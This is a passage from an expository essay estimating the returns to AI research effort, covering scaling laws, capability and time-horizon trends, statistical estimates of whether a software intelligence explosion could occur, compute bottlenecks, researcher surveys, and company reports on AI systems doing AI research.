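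Thompson and colleagues also estimated the percentage by which performance rises when computing power rises by 1%. It was 0.11% for drilling, 0.04% for protein folding and 0.02 to 0.04% for weather, where a smaller error counts as better performance. (They give 0.05% for the two games, but a percentage of an Elo rating has little meaning because the scale has no true zero.) All three fields are below the 0.2% at which the chip record would leave recalcitrance constant, and their difficulty exponents range from about 2 to 10. Excluding the gains from better software would raise these exponents.

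Users hardly noticed how much more computing each gain required, because computers became cheaper so quickly. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of a given amount of chess computing improved by about 48% a year, faster than programs increased their use of it. The price of the leading chess systems peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and has fallen since. In Go, spending jumped when developers borrowed supercomputers in 2008 and again with AlphaGo. If chips stopped getting cheaper, each further tenfold increase in computing power would cost ten times as much and add the same few points.

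### Scaling laws for language models

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a language model's error to the computing power, data or number of parameters behind it. The error, called loss, is a penalty for giving low probability to the words that actually come next in a text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential set of these curves in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Loss fell very smoothly as computing power rose:

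Loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here C is the computation spent on training. Halving the loss requires multiplying C by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2^20, or about a million. Cutting the loss by a tenth requires multiplying C by (1/0.9)^20, or about eight.

These figures are for total loss, part of which no model can remove because people's next words are never fully predictable. The rest, called reducible loss, falls by a larger proportion for the same increase in computation. For modern Transformers, the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give an exponent of 0.093 above an estimated floor of 1.9. At that rate, cutting reducible loss by a tenth takes (1/0.9)^(1/0.093), or about 3 times as much computation, and halving it takes about 1,700 times as much.

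| Reduction | Computation needed, total loss | Computation needed, reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 8 times | 3 times |
| One half | 1 million times | 1,700 times |

Each further 10% cut in error requires multiplying computing power by the same factor again, although it removes less error in absolute terms. The "Chinchilla" rule, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, but large increases in computing power still brought only small gains.

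In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord argues that AI progress from scaling has been fast and remarkably predictable per year, but poor per unit of computation. If accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of loss, Kaplan's law implies that the required computation grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely regard a problem as tractable when the power is much above 3. Ord compares scaling to brute-force search, where each small step forward multiplies the work.

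His other examples support the same conclusion. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much training computation as the model before. Users could clearly perceive the difference, but would have expected it from such an increase. OpenAI's chart for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, shows its score on a mathematics contest rising in a straight line, but each step along the computation axis multiplies the amount used. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers have paid for one millionfold increase in computation to halve the error. A second halving would take another millionfold increase, and he doubts that anybody could afford a third.

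Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, finds that performance also scales poorly with reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. He finds that most of the benefit comes from teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning, which moves much of the computation from training a model to running it.

Two of Ord's claims in the earlier essay are too strong. He says that better algorithms only reduce the computation needed by a constant factor and don't change the shape of the curve. But the switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed the exponent, so that halving reducible loss took 1,700 times the computation instead of about 31,000 times. He also takes the bend in the Chinchilla curve as a sign of even worse scaling than Kaplan's. But any power law with a floor bends on a chart of total loss, so the bend alone doesn't show that reducible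 loss became harder to cut.

Ord doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. Companies had enough room to increase spending a thousandfold and still expect a good return, especially if the result might replace a large part of human labor. He also thinks the practical effects of AI may grow much faster than its measured quality. Since people learn to think without reading the whole internet, he suspects someone may yet find a method that makes far better use of additional computation.

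### The same progress on two scales

Ord's essay cites Epoch AI's estimates that the computation used to train leading models grew fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same performance to about a third each year. Effective compute therefore grew about twelvefold a year. On Kaplan's curve, a fourfold increase reduces total loss by only 7%, and a twelvefold increase by only 12%. Progress looks much faster on tests of the models' abilities, though the rate depends on the test.

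The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI put the gain at about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In a September 2026 update, the rate was 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-4 scored 125.8 at its release in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. METR found that it grew by a steady percentage, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by Anthropic and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, were about four months.

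GPT-4 and GPT-5, the two OpenAI models with scores on both scales, show the difference. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points, or 19%, while the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 214, a factor of 61. That is almost six doublings, or about four index points per doubling. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, but this is only a third of a doubling. The yearly trends give fairly similar ratios. Fifteen points and three doublings a year make five points per doubling, and the slower pace before April 2024, about eight points a year with a doubling every seven months, gives nearly the same ratio.

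So the index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon, and the same models progress linearly on the index and exponentially on the time horizon. A pessimist can take the index as the better measure of intelligence. With training computation growing fourfold a year, each point came with about 10% more computation than the last, and the computation per extra point doubled every six months. On that reading, capability is rapidly becoming harder to gain, and only rising budgets obscure this.

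An optimist can reply that the time horizon is the better measure because AI research consists of long tasks. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year, while training computation grows fourfold. Each extra minute of task length then takes half as much computation as a year earlier, so recalcitrance is falling. This result depends on the recent acceleration and on not counting better algorithms as an input. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the computation per extra minute rises by about a fifth each year. Even at the faster rate, it rises by about half if one uses effective compute, which includes better algorithms and grew twelvefold.

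METR's latest measurements can't show whether the exponential trend has continued. In May 2026 it estimated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The set has too few tasks of that length to distinguish a model that can work for 20 hours from one that can work for 60.

Neither ratio includes the work of the researchers who designed the models, so both measure the computation required for better performance, not recalcitrance in Bostrom's full sense. They are still relevant to his scenario because an AI improving itself by training a larger successor would have to obtain the computation to do so.

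### Limits on prediction and the value of small gains

Benthall's argument about the limits of prediction gives a theoretical reason to expect curves of this kind. A machine could predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, by starting from better prior beliefs, or by getting better data. Improvements in calculation have to stop at some point. Benthall thinks a machine can't deliberately improve its prior, because the prior is by definition whatever it believed before it saw any evidence. He finds no limit for data and treats the recalcitrance there as unknown. He concedes that his argument isn't decisive.

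The floor in the scaling laws is an example of the limit on accuracy. A model that predicts text as well as the available information allows has no reducible loss left. But language models improved mainly through more hardware and more data, the two routes that Benthall does not rule out. His point about the prior is also weaker in practice than in theory. When researchers replaced the LSTM with the Transformer, they in effect gave the network a different prior, which they chose by testing both designs on data. A machine could run the same experiments on its successors.

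In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen answers a similar argument by the writer Ramez Naam. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, so that an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen objects that the AI could copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent. He also objects to holding computing power fixed, because if each improvement takes more, the AI can acquire more, as the developers of chess programs and language models did.

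He doubts that the hardest version of a problem is usually the one that matters. Finding the shortest route through many cities can take an astronomical amount of computation because the answer must be exact, but programmers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the best possible.

He accepts that returns diminish, but his main argument is that this does not make AI harmless. A mouse has 71 million neurons and a fly about 250,000, but it would be odd to call the mouse 284 times as intelligent. Humans have 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, humans still ended up in control of the planet. In chess, the best program of 2016 was rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. That gives it an expected score of 94% in one game and, ignoring draws, a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

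In chess, such an advantage, a lead of 476 points, takes about 90 times as much computing power at the historical rate of 242 points per tenfold increase. At the 137 points that Braun measured for his largest searches, it takes about 3,000 times as much. Whether that much computing power is worthwhile depends on the value of winning, which could easily be high enough for a company or an army.

But Branwen's reply is about the effects of intelligence, while recalcitrance is the effort needed to increase it. A chess program that wins every match doesn't make the next one easier to write. In Bostrom's equation, a small gain in ability speeds up later gains only if it makes the system much better at research on itself. That could happen if a slightly better model can finish experiments that its predecessor always abandoned halfway. But if the next improvement depends on another tenfold increase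 in training computation, the better model saves some design time and still has to wait for the chips.

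## Statistical estimates of the return to AI research effort

Efficiency gains and scaling curves don't show how much research went into them. Several studies therefore estimate the return to research effort, r, by comparing the growth of AI software with the growth of the effort behind it. Most central estimates of r for AI software are between 0.8 and 2, compared with about 5 for chips.

That range includes 1, the value above which recalcitrance falls and below which it rises, with software efficiency as the measure of system power. The same threshold applies if AI systems take over the research. Suppose that the number of artificial researchers a laboratory can run on its chips is proportional to the efficiency of its software, so that L = kA for some constant k. The idea production function then becomes

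(dA/dt)/A = δ k^λ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. Researchers call the result a software intelligence explosion, in which better software keeps accelerating progress without any growth in hardware or human staff.

### What goes into an estimate

An estimate of r requires one series for the state of the technology and another for research effort. Chess provides unusually good data on the technology. Developers have updated the open-source program Stockfish frequently since 2013, and later versions need less computing time to play as well as earlier ones. Erdil and colleagues plot this gain up to 2024 as a jagged upward line with a jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. For language models, by contrast, researchers usually must work from a single average growth rate.

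Measures of research effort include staff, published papers, contributions to a program's code, and spending. An estimate credits the people counted with any progress that came from sources the measure omits, such as ideas from neighboring fields or larger experiments. A head count also assumes that new recruits are as productive as the average researcher, though a fast-growing field may have to hire less productive people.

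Besides the naive ratio of growth rates, Erdil and colleagues describe three ways to fit the equation. Linear regression fits an approximate, logarithmic version of the equation to a series of observations. The other two methods treat progress as partly random, with an upward drift, small fluctuations and occasional jumps. Maximum likelihood finds the exponents that make the observed history most probable, and works best with plenty of data. Bayesian inference starts with a range of plausible values and uses the data to narrow it. This suits fields with little data, but the result depends partly on the starting range.

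Better statistical methods can't make up for uninformative data. A measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than the assumption that effort has no effect (λ = 0), but Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure does. This can happen even if research contributes to progress, because when effort and technology both rise smoothly, a simple time trend fits the technology about as well as effort does.

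The same problem makes it hard to separate λ from β. When a field hires more people every year but improves by the same percentage, the extra people may be repeating each other's work, or the remaining ideas may be harder to find. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions an extreme alternative for technology in general, in which ideas never get harder to find and the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. This would be hard to rule out for AI. If a laboratory grew from 1,000 researchers to 2,300 in a year, the logarithm would rise by only 12%, and no current measure of software progress is precise enough to detect a 12% change in its pace. In that case, a team of fixed size would double its software's efficiency at regular intervals, as Box 4 requires, but adding machine researchers would help very little, because they would repeat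 each other's work as much as people do.

Research also takes time to produce results. If effort grows at a steady rate, a constant delay doesn't affect the estimate of r, because it shifts the effort series in time without changing its growth rate. But after a hiring boom like the one that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the naive method underestimates r for a while, because new staff raise measured effort immediately and improve the software only later.

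### Chess, images and language

Besiroglu applied the economists' question to machine learning in his 2020 thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* In the survey of methods he later wrote with Erdil and Ho, the estimate of r for chess is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Tadepalli, who collects the published estimates, converts this to a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12. So the efficiency of chess software probably grew more slowly than the effort devoted to it, though an r slightly above 1 is possible.

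*GATE* cites the same survey for its default return of 1.25, which it describes as typical of software in fields such as computer vision and chess. One round number for several fields can easily hide a field with a return below 1. The difference matters here because the threshold of 1 lies between 0.83 and 1.25.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that software progress alone could plausibly lead to ever faster advances once AI systems do all the research. Tadepalli lists its estimate of r as 1 to 4, based on comparing how fast efficiency doubled in several fields with how fast inputs grew. He lists a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision, for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden.

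Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, produced separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, because they reasoned that more productive researchers publish more. (Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the measure as the number of different authors, but Ho and Whitfill write that they counted papers.) Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate of progress for each field, so they assumed that the rate was constant and used Bayesian inference.

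| Study | Field | Central r | Range | Rise in effort from one doubling to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 131% |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 | 19–100% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 78% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 73% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | 44–78% |
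| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 44% |

The last column is calculated from r. Effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) while efficiency doubles, and if both grow steadily, effort also rises by this factor from one doubling to the next. For chips the increase was about 15%. All the central estimates for AI software are well above that, so it has been harder to keep improving at a constant percentage rate than chips were. Cunningham and colleagues likewise read the historical studies as showing that software progress would slow down if the number of human staff stopped growing and they had no other help.

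The language-model estimate is the strongest evidence for an r above 1, since its whole 90% interval is above 1. But that interval doesn't allow for the possibility that papers are a poor measure of effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Transformer uses "residual connections", an idea that came largely from computer vision, so research outside language modeling contributed to progress within it. Their assumption of constant progress could also be wrong, because models trained to reason at length may have accelerated it.

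The individual exponents are less believable than r. Chan and colleagues give averages over the three fields of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated work and also made each other more productive. Ho and Whitfill themselves call a λ above 1 unrealistic, but they hope that the ratio is still about right. That is reasonable, because the two growth rates determine the ratio much more directly than they determine either exponent.

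### Two conditions for an explosion

These estimates all assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore treats research as a collection of tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If a model starts to write better code with the same computing power, that counts as progress in efficiency, because the model could already write code.

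The tasks that only people can do eventually limit what gains in efficiency alone can achieve. An AI might write all of a laboratory's code in seconds, but if people still have to choose the experiments, research moves only as fast as they choose. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the laboratory has to spread a fixed stock of chips over all of them, so each task gets less computing power. An explosion therefore requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to exceed 1.

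The efficiency return is the naive ratio, applied mainly to inference rather than training:

r_E = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

At these two annual rates, compounded continuously, efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of the leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of cumulative research then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

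Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli has to infer capability from METR's time horizon. He orders the tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He also assumes that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k). With his estimate of 1.31 for k, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work that people still have to do. The capability return is

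r_C = k·s·g_h / [(1 − σ)·g_R]

Here g_h, the growth rate of the time horizon, is 1.93 a year, and s, the share of that growth due to software rather than larger training runs, is 0.46. The growth of research effort, g_R, is again 0.86. The last parameter, σ, measures how easily extra work on one research task can make up for missing work on another. Tadepalli takes σ = 0.61 from *GATE* and gets a capability return of 3.45.

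That return looks well above 1, but two of its inputs are weak. The value of k comes from the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. The best models' time horizons have already reached about that length, so the formula now depends on tasks longer than any in the data. If Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52, which on its own would lower the capability return to about 1.4. He also acknowledges that nobody has estimated σ for AI research. Setting it to zero, so that no task can make up for another, would lower the return to about 1.3. Both changes together would lower it to about 0.5.

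To see how such uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew values for all six inputs at random 200,000 times.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

In 37% of the draws only the capability return exceeded 1, in 7% only the efficiency return did, and in the remaining 7% neither did. The 49% is the share of draws in which both returns exceeded 1, using ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence and a model that may be wrong. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion.

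### Why efficiency progress dominates the uncertainty

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing the five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the draws where efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth, and in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

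Efficiency matters this much because its return is so close to the threshold. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and its baseline is 1.07, so a small change in the numerator can reverse the outcome. The capability return is usually well above the threshold, so growth in the time horizon barely affects the result, even though it gets far more public attention.

The numerator, efficiency progress, is also very uncertain. Tadepalli's range for it is 0.42 to 2.02 a year, compared with 0.64 to 1.15 for the growth of research effort. His baseline for efficiency progress, 0.92 a year, gives half the weight to the estimate from inference prices (1.17) and a sixth each to the estimates for predicting text (0.99), recognizing images (0.92) and innovations that help equally at any scale (0.09).

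The figure of 0.09 pulls the average down considerably. Without it, and with the other weights in the same proportions, efficiency progress would be about 1.08 a year and the return about 1.26. But Tadepalli doesn't include the sixfold annual gain from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which by itself would give a return of about 2.1. Choosing between these figures partly means choosing what to count as software progress, so more precise measurement alone would not settle it.

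The periods don't match either. The staff figures begin in late 2022, but the price data cover April 2024 to November 2025 and the other estimates reach back to about 2012. If research staff grew more slowly in the 2010s than after ChatGPT, dividing the older efficiency gains by the recent growth in staff underestimates r.

### Researchers and their computers

Laboratories greatly expanded their computing power while they were hiring, and researchers used much of it to test ideas, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress to credit to the researchers. If larger experiments produced many of the discoveries, a calculation that counts only people overstates what more people could achieve with the same computers. Tadepalli's model doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that computing power is used only to run artificial researchers and that experiments need none.

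Ho and Whitfill made a second calculation that treats both as inputs, using data on OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT. If g_L is the growth rate of staff and g_K that of computing power, total research input grows at the rate

g_F = ε·g_K + (1 − ε)·g_L

Here ε is the percentage by which research input rises when computing power rises by 1%. In a competitive market, ε should equal computing's share of the research budget. In 2024 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing for research, so computing's share was 59%. A calculation that counts only research staff, includes their equity and uses a broader definition of research gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill settle on 67%.

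They estimate that computing power grew at 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. Staff alone would give an r of 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. Counting computing power as well gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The same laboratory therefore has increasing returns or slightly diminishing ones, depending on whether its computers count as research effort. The budget share makes little difference, since a share of 59% gives an r of 0.99 and a share of 75% gives 0.93.

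A software intelligence explosion would be harder to achieve than this suggests, because the scenario assumes that computing power stops growing. Only research labor could then increase, so the relevant return is (1 − ε)·r, or about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill apply the same factor of one third to their estimates based on papers and write that all of them fall below 1. The central values do, including the one for language models, which drops from 1.89 to 0.63, but the top of its interval is still 1.07.

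Chan and colleagues quote the uncorrected central values of r, 1.2 to 1.9, and infer that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. They discuss computing power as a separate obstacle on which the evidence is mixed. The researchers who estimated these values also published a correction that reverses the conclusion, but a reader who sees only the values could easily miss it.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

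The correction by a factor of three assumes that a 1% increase in labor always adds the same percentage to research input, however little computing power each researcher has. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this assumption by estimating the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor. This elasticity is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its computing power per employee when the price of computing falls by 1% relative to wages.

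| Elasticity | Effect of adding researchers with fixed computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Researchers can replace computing power | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Researchers help, but less than if computing power also grew | (1 − ε)·r above 1 |
| Below 1 | Research input reaches a ceiling | Ideas get easier to find (β below 0) |

Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, so an elasticity below 1 would in practice rule out an explosion.

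One estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that researchers can readily replace computing power.

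Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate using the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its best model. This may be the useful input because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The best models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. With this input, the elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

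The data aren't good enough to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research computing to training computing only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was one to three, and they applied it to every laboratory in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments is constant, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also means that training computing appears on both sides of the equation they fitted, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation. The estimate of −0.10 is therefore weak evidence of how laboratories trade researchers against experiments. The estimate of 2.58 relies on the same ratio, and both estimates use some wage data from job advertisements and salary websites.

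The main disagreement is whether experiments have to grow along with the best models. Eth and Davidson observe that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so progress could continue to speed up on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that a better algorithm improves the best model by the same proportion, which leaves the number of full-size experiments unchanged. Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments, as they do with scaling laws. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is good enough, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many, but this raises the number of useful experiments only once. For that number to keep rising on the same chips, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller experiments were enough. That is possible, but no study has measured it.

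### Which researchers to count

The estimates depend even more on which people are counted than on how computing power is treated. Tadepalli counts the staff of the leading laboratories, but he also reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year. The table below divides his four measures of efficiency progress by three measures of effort.

| Measure of efficiency progress | r, leading laboratories' staff | r, their staff and computing power | r, staff across the sector |
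|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices without hardware | 1.36 | 1.02 | 5.7 |
| Accuracy at predicting text | 1.15 | 0.86 | 4.8 |
| Accuracy at recognizing images | 1.07 | 0.80 | 4.4 |
| Innovations that help equally at any scale | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

If effort is measured by staff across the sector, AI software looks about as easy to improve as chips. The true value of r is probably lower, because the leading laboratories do much of the work that matters at large scale and their share of the sector has been growing. But counting only those laboratories gives an estimate that is too low, because they also build on published research. Ho and Whitfill expect that academic staff and computing power have grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. They add that outside ideas may often be less useful because nobody has tested them in the largest models.

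Tadepalli's simulation doesn't cover this possibility, since his lowest figure for the growth of research effort is equivalent to 90% a year. That is probably why research effort accounts for only 11% of the uncertainty in his results. If the range extended down to 23%, research effort would account for much more, and an explosion would occur in more than 49% of the draws.

All the values in the table are finite, so by every estimate the number of people needed for each doubling of efficiency has risen. Bostrom's constant effort per doubling would require no growth in research effort, which nobody reports. Whether r is above 1 remains unsettled, because reasonable definitions of "progress" and "researcher" give values on either side. If computing power is fixed and researchers can't fully replace it, most of the estimates based on the leading laboratories fall below 1.

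Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid some of these choices by asking how much each improvement in AI speeds up AI research. In their calibration, progress sustains its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate 9% per point for the period since coding agents launched, based on AI engineers' reported gains from the tools, and they think the figure has been rising.

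## What AI researchers and laboratories report

Growth rates show that AI software improved while research effort rose, but not how much of the improvement the effort caused. AI researchers have some direct knowledge of this, and several groups have surveyed them. More recently, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research their own AI systems do, which give some evidence about whether AI has begun to change the pace of progress.

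### If one input had grown half as much

AI Impacts helped to run a survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 with almost identical questions. In 2022, AI Impacts (2023) surveyed people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major conferences, and 738 of them answered. In one question, they estimated how much less AI would have progressed if a single input had grown only half as much as it did. There were five inputs: researcher effort, cheaper computing, training data, funding and better algorithms. In a similar thought experiment, Chan and colleagues argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers.

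Even a respondent with perfect knowledge could not use this question to tell us whether ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose that effort and technology had both been growing steadily, and that effort then grew at half its usual rate g_L for T years. According to the idea production function, the share of the technology's doublings that would still have happened is

ln(2e^(x/2) − 1) / x, where x = λ·g_L·T

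An accurate answer would help to estimate duplicated work but not difficulty, because the difficulty exponent β reduces the real and the imagined progress in the same proportion and so cancels out. Tadepalli puts annual growth in research and engineering staff across the sector at 23%. On that figure, over ten years with λ at 1, the field would have achieved 74% of its doublings, so the right answer is 26% less progress, whether β is 0.2 or 2. With λ at 0.5, the right answer is 17% less.

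The choice of unit matters here too. If software efficiency tripled every year for a decade, losing 26% of the doublings would leave efficiency 94% lower at the end than it would otherwise have been. A respondent could defend either 26% or 94% as "how much less progress" there would have been.

The inputs also overlap. Funding pays for researchers and computers, and researchers produce the algorithms, so adding up the five answers counts the same progress several times. All the inputs grew together, so respondents never saw what happens when one lags. AI Impacts also warns that wording had large effects on answers in these surveys. The 2022 respondents answered before AI systems could do much of the research, so their answers can't show what happens when AI systems do.

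Researchers may find it easier to judge what limits their own projects. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 of them. More respondents named talent than computing power when asked what was important to a project's success, what limited which projects they pursued, and what they would spend extra money on. They also rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of computing power. Academic and industrial researchers gave similar answers.

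This seems to conflict with OpenAI's 2024 budget, in which computing for research cost more than salaries. But a laboratory's largest expense isn't necessarily what it most lacks, and most of the 400 presumably never trained a model at the largest scale. Even if each project is short of talent, doubling the number of researchers wouldn't necessarily double the field's progress.

### How much of the work AI does

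The best-known company figure is the share of code written by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This share is measured in lines and is fairly conservative, because the count misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include some that other programs generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

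At Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 figure. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But counting this as four years of added effort is too generous if the company had never thought the work worth that much of an engineer's time.

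In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, based on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, where the AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. It collaborated with people or led in more than 90% of the work, and was fully autonomous in none. Anthropic derived these shares by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records.

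The 80% and 26% figures are compatible because Claude can write code without leading the work, as when an engineer directs it closely through each step.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its report puts agents' work at 3.1 workdays, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The Rundown AI adds that the figure counts running time rather than useful research, and that OpenAI's count of researchers includes people in support roles. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

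| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80%, May 2026 | Lines of merged code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level, second quarter of 2026 | Lines merged per engineer per day |
| Anthropic | 26%, August 2026 | Research and development work that Claude leads |
| OpenAI | 3.1 workdays | Running time of agents |
| OpenAI | 100-fold rise in six months, reported July 2026 | Share of research computing spent running coding models internally |

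Each company measured itself by its own definitions, so the figures can't be used to compare the two. All five figures measure activity rather than discoveries. The hundredfold rise is also hard to interpret without a starting level, since the share could have gone from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%.

Sources also disagree about whether OpenAI's agents are getting better at research. OpenAI reports better results on longer, more complex tasks, though its charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), sees no improvement in the company's data on real research tasks. If he is right, the use of agents is growing more because they are cheaper or more convenient than because they are better at research.

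Anthropic's tests show clear improvement, mainly on tasks with a fixed goal. In one test, the model must speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another project, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

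The evidence on research judgment is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. In 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. These results don't show that Claude would choose better than a researcher over a whole project.

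### The effect on the pace

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

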